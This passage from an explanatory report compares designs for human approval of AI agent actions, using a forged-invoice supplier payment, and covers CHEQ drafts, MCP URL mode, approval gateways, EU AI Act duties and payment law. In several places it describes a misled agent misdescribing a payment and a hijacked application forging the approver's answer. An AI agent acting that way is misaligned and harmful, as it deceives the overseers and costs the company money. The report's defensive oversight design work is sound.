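5. The confirmation server fetches a description of the payment, signed by the platform, and displays it.
6. If the user accepts, the confirmation server adds its own signature and returns the description to the platform. If she refuses, it reports the refusal.
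7. The agent checks the result address until it finds the outcome.

The platform sends the description directly to the confirmation server, so the language model can't alter it. Each detail can also have a plain-language explanation, and the warning about the new account could go there. CHEQ guarantees that the user sees the real request, but the user may still approve a harmful one. In Anthropic's trial, most testers approved a dangerous command that was displayed correctly. Rosenberg and colleagues' claim that CHEQ removes any risk of the model making a call that the user doesn't want is therefore too strong.

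CHEQ can also keep data from the agent. In the draft's example, a user wants an agent to help her transfer money without the language model receiving her account numbers. The bank offers a tool called "transfer funds" that takes no amount or account as input. When the agent calls it, the bank sends the user to its own page, where she enters the details. The agent learns only that the transfer has taken place.

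This would prevent the agent from copying a wrong account number off an invoice. But somebody at the company would have to enter every payment by hand, which is the work the agent was supposed to do. It would also help only if that person took the number from a reliable record rather than from the forged invoice. The method makes more sense for a private customer who transfers money now and then.

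Some of CHEQ's assumptions are hard to meet in a company. The platform has to detect that an agent is calling, for example from its account or network address, so an agent that used the clerk's own login might pass as the clerk. The person who confirms must have an account with the confirmation server, and the platform must also be able to identify her. In the draft's steps, the confirmation page goes to the agent's own user, here the clerk, and the draft doesn't explain how a request would reach the finance manager.

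If every service ran its own confirmation server, the manager might have to learn twenty screens and look for her past approvals in twenty places. Rosenberg and colleagues anticipated this and suggested letting users choose one trusted server for all their services. They acknowledged that this might be controversial, since each service would have to accept confirmations from a company it didn't control.

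### What happened to CHEQ

Rosenberg and colleagues issued a renamed version in October 2025, and it expired in April 2026 without a successor. Drafts at the Internet's standards body lapse after six months unless someone renews them, so the expiry doesn't mean anyone rejected the idea. But no working group had adopted the draft, and the original version had left the signature format for later.

Two of the three, Rosenberg and Jennings, then published *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* in July 2026. It doesn't mention CHEQ but keeps CHEQ's central requirement that confirmation must happen in ordinary code, outside the language model. They argue that only the owner of a service can determine which of its operations need confirmation. The owner would mark those operations and supply readable names for their details, since nobody can expect a user to check raw JSON.

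The two documents differ on the display. In the July draft, the agent's own program (though not its model) shows the details, collects the answer and calls the service. This divides the work between two of the candidates, much as form mode does, and has the same weakness, because the service has to trust the agent's program to report the answer truthfully. Rosenberg and Jennings recognise this problem when one agent works through another. They ask how the second agent could verify that a confirmation came from the user and not from the first agent's hallucination, and call for cryptographic proof. The July draft continues an older document that CHEQ cited, so it is not a retreat from CHEQ.

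### URL mode: the service's own page

MCP's published specification includes a second form of elicitation, URL mode, that comes close to CHEQ's flow. The server gives the application a web address, and the user completes the sensitive step on a page that the application can't read. Barbettini and Dawson proposed URL mode to handle passwords, payments and permission to use other companies' services safely. MCP added it in November 2025, and the design may still change, according to the documentation.

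The steps resemble form mode up to the point where the server asks its question:

1. The application calls the payment tool, and the server answers with an address and a message explaining why the user should open it.
2. The application shows the full address and asks for consent to open it. It must not load the page beforehand.
3. The page opens in a browser window whose contents neither the application nor the model can inspect.
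4. The server checks who has opened the page, shows her the payment, and records her answer.
5. The application sends the original call again, and the server consults its own record to see whether she has confirmed.

In URL mode, a hijacked application can't fake the user's approval, because the approval goes straight from her browser to the platform. When the application reports "accept", this means only that she agreed to open the page. The address mustn't log her in automatically, or a malicious application could open the page and approve the payment as her.

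The identity check in step 4 guards against a particular attack. Suppose Alice starts a request to connect her account at some service to an outside one, but sends the link to Bob, who uses the same service, instead of opening it herself. Bob believes he is connecting his own account and agrees. Without a check, the service would attach Bob's outside account to Alice's account, and she could then use it. For this kind of connection, MCP requires the server to ensure that the person who completes the process is the one who started it.

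The same check gets in the way of four-eyes review. If the platform applied it to payments, and the clerk who started the request forwarded the link to the finance manager, the platform would have to turn the manager away. The platform would do better to use the link for the clerk's part, such as entering the reason for the payment, and send the manager a separate request under her own name. To do that, it needs a record of who approves what at this company.

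A server can use URL mode or form mode only if the application supports that mode. Vercel, a hosting company, reports that the choice between them often depends on this support, although the specification bases it on how sensitive the data is. Outside MCP, the Agent Client Protocol, which connects agents to programs such as code editors, has adopted both modes, and Agent Client Protocol (2026) declared the feature stable in July.

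### The organisation's approval system

The company's own approval system keeps records that none of the other candidates has. Its records can show that the finance manager may approve payments of up to $100,000, that she is on holiday until Thursday, that her deputy's limit is lower, and that the clerk can't approve her own request. The system can apply the same rules to every agent and service, and an auditor can find all the approvals in one place. Managers already use such systems to approve expenses and purchases.

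For the supplier's payment, the process could run like this:

1. A gateway between the agent and the payment platform holds the call and opens an approval request.
2. The approval system works out who may approve it and removes anyone who took part in making the request.
3. It notifies that person by email, by chat message or in a queue of open tasks.
4. She logs in, reads the request and answers.
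5. The system stores the approval record and informs the gateway, which has the policy decision point evaluate the payment again, as ARAP requires.

*The Human Gate* (Wang, 2026) describes a gateway of this kind sold by TrueFoundry. The gateway holds a tool call that matches a rule, creates an approval request and notifies someone. Wang argues that MCP leaves room for this because it deliberately doesn't standardise a single approval interface.

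Companies can send approval requests through tools they already have, and the choice of tool affects what the manager sees. A ticketing tool, which tracks each request as a numbered case, can hold the invoice, comments and several approvals in sequence. An access-governance tool records who has which permissions and who must approve new ones, so it suits requests for database access better than supplier payments. A chat message gets a quick answer but leaves little room for evidence. For a 48,000-dollar payment, the chat message should probably link to the full request and have no approve button.

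If the company has connected its supplier records and the payment platform's history, the full request could look like this:

```
Approval request 73                        waiting since 09:00

Pay supplier-311    48,000.00 USD    invoice INV-2291
Requested by        accounts-payable agent, on the clerk's instruction
Sent to you because the amount is above 10,000 USD

Account             1029387702   changed last week
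Phone check         NOT DONE
Purchase order      PO-1187, goods received

[Approve]    [Reject]    [Ask for a phone check]
```

This screen is the most informative of the four, but only because of the connections behind it. Without them, the approval system can display only what the agent's request contained, so the manager would see the same details as on the identity provider's screen. Someone has to build and maintain each connection, and a company with forty services may connect only the most important ones.

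### Waiting for hours or days

Approval by a second person can take much longer than a prompt on the user's own screen. Software that waits for it is usually durable, meaning that it saves its progress, shuts down, and continues from the same step when the answer arrives, even if the computer has restarted. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, from Cloudflare's documentation, gives minutes as the typical wait for an MCP elicitation and months or even years for a durable workflow.

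Cloudflare's example is an expense claim. The program checks the claim, pauses for up to seven days and processes it after approval. With the same settings, the supplier's payment would follow this timetable:

| Time | What happens if the manager hasn't answered |
|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The workflow saves the payment and asks for approval |
| Monday, 13:00 | The manager gets a reminder |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | The request goes to someone more senior |
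| The following Monday, 09:00 | The wait ends and the workflow stops with an error |

If she approves at 14:20 on Monday, as in the earlier example, she will have had one reminder, and the later steps won't run because the workflow is no longer waiting.

A developer who copied the example without changes would get a weak control. The function that approves a claim takes the approver's name from whoever calls it, and the code shown doesn't check whether that person has any authority. The list of waiting approvals has a placeholder amount of 0, which the developer is supposed to replace. After approval, the program processes the saved claim without running any policy again. The durable workflow is only meant to handle the waiting, so these gaps aren't faults in it, but the company still has to fill them.

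A question on the application's screen also works poorly when approval takes a long time. The `requestState` string in an MCP elicitation should expire quickly, so an answer the next morning would probably be too late. MCP's official Tasks extension is for slow work. The server returns a handle, which the application uses to check for the result from time to time, according to Model Context Protocol's list of changes for July 2026. The company's gateway could use Tasks to tell the agent that the payment is waiting while the manager deals with the request elsewhere.

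The clerk may have gone home by the time the manager answers. Rosenberg and Jennings describe a similar case, in which a customer asks a bank's agent for a loan in the evening and no supervisor is available until morning. The customer may have closed the chat window by then, so the agent needs another way to reach her, such as a text message or an email. Rosenberg and Jennings point out that the agents and services involved have to establish in advance whether she can be reached this way.

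An outside bank or payment platform would also need proof it can verify, such as a transaction token, because it has no reason to trust the company's ticketing tool. And many people use agents outside any organisation. A traveller who lets an agent book her flights has no approval system with delegations and audit records, so she would have to rely on the application, her identity provider or the airline.

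## What divides the candidates and what evidence bears on it

The company has five things to consider when deciding who shows the finance manager the 48,000-dollar payment: who writes the text she reads, who knows enough to write it, how many prompts she gets, who is responsible for a bad approval, and whether her screen should follow a common standard. None of the four candidates is best on all five. The evidence is mostly arguments and product documents, with few measurements.

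### Who writes the text

The agent can describe the payment in its own words, or ordinary software can build the description from the call that will run. The payment platform is best placed to build it because it carries out the payment. A company gateway that holds the call could also do it, as could the agent application if its developers kept the model's text off the approval screen. The identity provider is a weaker choice because it usually displays what the application sends.

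The agent's own description is easier to read than a list of fields, and it may include the reason for the payment. But a misled agent would then write the text meant to expose its mistake. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested 15 language models as approvers, but no people. The models refused 98% of harmful requests when trusted software built the display from the actual call, compared with 30% when the agent described the call. With the software-built display, they also refused 16% of harmless requests.

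That difference matters directly to companies that use a model as the approver. It is weaker evidence about the finance manager, because people can miss a danger even when it is displayed accurately, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

The wrong refusals also cost the company money, but under the earlier cost model, which uses invented figures, it should accept them in exchange for catching more errors. The ordinary 48,000-dollar payment would be worth about 161 dollars to the company with an approver who caught 98% of errors and wrongly refused 16% of good payments. It would be worth about 128 dollars with an approver who caught 30% of errors and never refused a good payment.

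A display built from the call still wouldn't expose the forged invoice unless it also included the payment history. The payment platform has that history, which is the best reason to let it write the display text.

A trial with finance staff could measure how much the display matters. Each person would review a set of payments that included one planted error, and would see the agent's description, the fields of the call, or the fields alongside the payment history. The trial would need about 93 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the catch rate from 30% to 50%. It should also count how many good payments each group rejects.

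### Purpose and consequences

To judge a payment, the manager needs to know why the company wants to make it and what will happen if it goes through, and different parties hold these facts.

| What is wrong | Agent application | Identity provider | Payment platform | Company's approval system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The account number is forged | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can see that the account is new | Can tell if it has the payment history |
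| The agent matched the invoice to the wrong order | Has both documents | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can tell if it has the order records |
| The clerk asked only for invoices due this week, and this one isn't | Has her instruction | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can tell if the request includes her instruction |
| The company is disputing the delivery | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can tell if it has the purchasing records |

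The payment platform has the most information about a payment's consequences but almost none about its purpose, while the agent application has the opposite problem. The platform will therefore show the same warning for a real change to a supplier's bank as for a forged one.

In a similar example from the OpenID Foundation, an agent attempts a vendor payment above a threshold and a manager approves it "through the organization's existing process". That favours the company's approval system, but the Foundation doesn't explain how that system would get the facts in the table.

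McGuinness's draft profile, ARAP, has fields for some of them. An access request can include a business justification, an identifier for the agent's conversation, and a link to the document that prompted the request. For the supplier's payment, the link could lead to the purchase order. But the approval system must not rely on the conversation identifier or the link for authorization unless it has verified them independently. Having the system fetch the order from the purchasing records itself would be safer, since the agent might have linked to the wrong one.

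The purpose can also change during the work. *Authorization denied is no longer enough* separates a session, which determines where an agent can continue working, from a mission, which is the reason it may continue. The clerk's session could still be valid on Thursday even though she cancelled the payment run on Wednesday. The essay leaves approval decisions to whichever part of the system owns the mission. None of the four candidates automatically has that role, so the company would have to assign it, probably to its approval system.

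An approval system connected to both the purchasing records and the payment history is therefore the best candidate on this question. The company can check whether those connections are worth building by reviewing last year's mistaken payments and noting whose records would have exposed each one. If nearly all the mistakes involved changed accounts, a warning from the payment platform might be enough.

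### Thirteen prompts for one invoice

Each party has a reason to require approval, but if they all do, the approver's attention suffers. Suppose an agent clears an invoice through four services, by emailing the supplier, closing the purchase order, posting the invoice to the accounts and making the payment. The application prompts for approval before every call, the identity provider prompts before issuing a token for each service, and each service requires its own confirmation. The approval system prompts only for the payment. If all these prompts go to the finance manager, she gets thirteen for one invoice.

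| Who asks | Email | Purchase order | Accounts | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent application | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Identity provider | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The four services | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Approval system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 13 |

Moving the prompts into a shared inbox still leaves thirteen entries. Merging entries about the same action cuts them to four, and one remains if the company's policy requires approval only for the payment. The reduction depends on whether the application, the identity provider and the services accept the company's policy and approval record instead of sending their own prompts.

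With ten such invoices a day, the manager would answer 130 separate prompts or 10 merged ones. If the prompts were separate, she would reach her fiftieth during the fourth invoice, and Anthropic's testers were missing nearly everything by their fiftieth.

McGuinness warns that agents can generate enough requests to overwhelm human reviewers and make a deployment unusable. Besides class approvals, the draft's remedies include approving related requests in a batch and letting rules approve low-risk ones. These reduce the number of prompts, but a reviewer approving a batch can miss one bad payment among eleven good ones.

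Shared inboxes already exist. *Requests*, documentation from the access-management software vendor Frontegg, describes a page that lists every pending agent request across an organisation. The US Department of Justice's *Approving Access Requests* describes a similar list of requests for roles, entitlements and accounts, with each request's full details open by default. Both pages show that a shared inbox is practical, but neither measures whether approvers make better decisions with one.

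Separate prompts can give the manager a second chance to notice the forgery, because the platform's prompt may include account history that the application's prompt leaves out. A merged request should therefore keep the platform's warning as well as the first description that arrived. A shared inbox is also a more valuable target, because an attacker who controls it can alter what the manager sees about every service.

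The company's approval system does better on this question, at least for a manager who deals with several services. A programmer watching one coding agent would gain little from a separate inbox. To measure the benefit, a company could randomly assign approvers to separate prompts or a merged inbox for a month, plant the same harmless test errors in both, and compare how many errors each group caught and how long the work took.

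### Who answers for a bad approval

The EU's AI Act deals with this partly by dividing the duty of oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If the company bought its agent application, the vendor would be the provider and the company the deployer. If the company developed the agent for its own use, it would be both.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a high-risk system to have suitable interface tools that let people oversee it effectively during use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to implement, or both. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output.

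The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The next paragraph, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when implementing the measures the provider indicated.

| Duty | Who has it | What it would mean for the payment |
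|---|---|---|
| Make effective oversight possible | Provider | The vendor lets a person see and stop each payment |
| Identify the oversight measures | Provider | The vendor specifies that large payments need approval |
| Put the measures in place | Provider, deployer or both | The vendor supplies a prompt, or the company uses its own approval system |
| Choose and support the people | Deployer | The company appoints a manager who knows the suppliers and gives her time to check |

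These articles therefore allow either the vendor's application or the company's system to run the interface. They give no separate role to an identity provider or payment platform that only displays a prompt. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* adds that, where appropriate, the oversight measures should include built-in limits that the system can't override. A payment gate written in ordinary code fits that description better than an instruction to the model.

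The duties don't apply yet. Under the amending law on EUR-Lex, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and on 2 August 2028 for those connected with regulated products. For most systems already on the market by the relevant date, the duties apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

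The accounts-payable agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that classifying a system by use depends on its purpose, function and context. Its examples include ranking job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, and paying invoices isn't much like either. For systems that qualify, the article warns that an organisation chart isn't enough to document human oversight. A company would do better to record who the approver is, what training she had and what she can see.

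It is also unclear how an authority would test whether oversight works. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive empirical evaluations. A checklist could confirm that the manager's screen has a reject button and shows the full account number, but finding out whether she uses them would require a test with planted errors.

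Who loses the 48,000 dollars depends on payment law, not on the AI Act's oversight duties, and the first question is whether the payer authorised the transaction. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015), if a payer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it correctly. A record that someone used the payer's credentials doesn't necessarily prove that she authorised it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment promptly, but the payer bears the loss if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A business customer can agree with its bank to drop the rules on proof and on sharing losses.

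Those protections don't help much with the forged invoice, because the manager did approve the payment. Under the directive, a bank has carried out a transfer correctly if it sent the money to the account number the payer supplied, even if that number was wrong. The bank must still make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted, usually governs transfers between businesses in the United States. If the bank and the company agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank followed it in good faith, the company generally bears the loss even from an unauthorised payment. The company avoids the loss if it can prove that the thief didn't get access through its staff or from a source it controlled.

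In the example, the loss would therefore fall first on the company, whichever party showed the prompt. That is a strong argument for letting the company control the interface or at least set its requirements. The company might recover money from a vendor whose screen left out the account number, but that would depend largely on their contract. It is less clear who would bear the loss if a hijacked application forged the manager's answer, since the company had given that application its credentials. A signature from the manager's own device would help establish whether she had answered. Courts may eventually settle such cases, but the company can settle much of the question now through its contracts, which should state who pays if the display omits or misreports a payment detail.

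### Whether to standardise the approver's screen

ARAP leaves the approver's screen and inbox to each product, and McGuinness states that this side is not interoperable "by design".

The draft defines only a few parts of an interface. A denial can include display hints, such as a title and a short description, which the enforcement point may ignore. The approval system can also supply a web address where the approver can review the request. The enforcement point must not show that address to the clerk unless she is authorised as an approver or administrator.

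One reason for leaving the interface out of a standard is that companies already have approval systems, with their own forms and rules for routing requests. *Authorization denied is no longer enough* names products from ServiceNow, SailPoint and Okta as possible ways to handle approval, along with risk engines and AI supervisors, which may not need a screen. A standard that covered all of these would take longer to write, and fewer companies could adopt it without replacing software they already use.

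Vendors can also improve their screens without waiting for a standards body. Okta's *Redesigned Approver Experience for Access Requests* (2025) describes a screen that requires fewer clicks and puts the information needed for a decision at the top. Okta says this helps approvers make faster and better-informed decisions, but this is a vendor's description of its own product, not a test.

The vendors also have a commercial interest in the design. The OpenID Foundation's announcement of the draft quotes supporters from Okta and SailPoint. Both sell approval software, and ARAP would let them connect to more agents while keeping their own approval screens. This interest doesn't make the design wrong, but customers who want to combine several vendors' inboxes may have different priorities.

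The omission is a serious problem for those customers. Suppose a large company uses five approval systems and its staff use three different inbox programs. Connecting every inbox to every system takes fifteen integrations, whereas with a common interface each of the eight products would only need to implement that interface once. The review address helps a little, because an inbox can link to it, but the manager still has to use five different screens.

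Safety is a more serious concern, because a product could conform to ARAP while showing the manager only "Approve vendor payment". An auditor therefore can't tell what the manager saw just from knowing that the company follows the standard.

A reasonable compromise would be to standardise the minimum information for each kind of action and leave the layout to vendors. European payment rules already do something like this by requiring the bank to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. For supplier payments, the minimum could also include the full account number and whether the company has paid that account before. ARAP allows later profiles to define additional fields and rules for using them, so a payment profile could add these requirements without changing the basic message exchange.

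The choice of minimum fields should depend on which ones help people catch errors. The OpenID Foundation expects interoperability testing of the draft. Testers could extend it by sending the same forged payment, with a changed account, through several products and asking approvers what they noticed. There would be little reason to standardise the content if people caught the change equally well on every screen, but wide variation would make it hard to defend leaving the content to each vendor.

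### Dividing the work among three parties

The company doesn't have to give the whole job to one candidate. The payment platform could decide the content, the identity provider could display it, and the company's approval system could keep the record:

1. The payment platform describes the payment from the actual call, adds that the account is new, and signs the description.
2. The approval system chooses an eligible approver and adds the purchase order and the result of any phone check.
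3. The identity provider authenticates the manager and shows her all of this on her phone, with the source of each item.
4. Her device signs a digest of the displayed details together with her answer.
5. The approval system stores the details, the answer and both signatures, and the policy decision point evaluates the payment again.

Each party would do the part it is best equipped for. The drafts described earlier already include some of the pieces, such as a payment description signed by the platform and a separate server that displays it, but the company would have to combine them with its own records. The company also has to supply the purchase order, so deciding the content is a shared job even in this arrangement.

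The handovers create new ways for an approval to fail. If the identity provider's screen has room for only a short message, it might show the amount and the supplier's name but drop the warning about the new account, leaving the manager with an accurate prompt that lacks the warning she needs. The company should require the identity provider to show every mandatory field or refuse to display the request. The approval system should also compare the details her device signed with the description it received from the platform.

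That comparison makes it easier to find out who was responsible. If the warning is missing from the platform's signed description, the platform left it out. If the warning is in the description but not in the details she signed, it was lost on the way to her or when the request was displayed. If both contain it and she approved anyway, the company should look at her training and workload. The record can't prove what appeared on her screen, so some disputes would remain.

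The arrangement is also less reliable than a single system. If each of the three services works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, at least one will be down for about 26 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours for one service. McGuinness recommends that enforcement points block the action when they can't determine the status of a request. An outage should therefore delay payments without letting unapproved ones through, but the company would need a plan for urgent invoices.

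Whether it is worth dividing the three jobs depends on the action. For large supplier payments, the extra work seems reasonable, particularly if the platform belongs to another company and can see the account history. If the company's approval system already has that history and builds its display from the call, it could do all three jobs, but the same system would then both show the payment and keep the evidence of what it showed. When a coding agent wants to delete files on a programmer's own laptop, the application has nearly all the relevant information and the programmer is already there, so sending the question through two other companies would mostly add delay.
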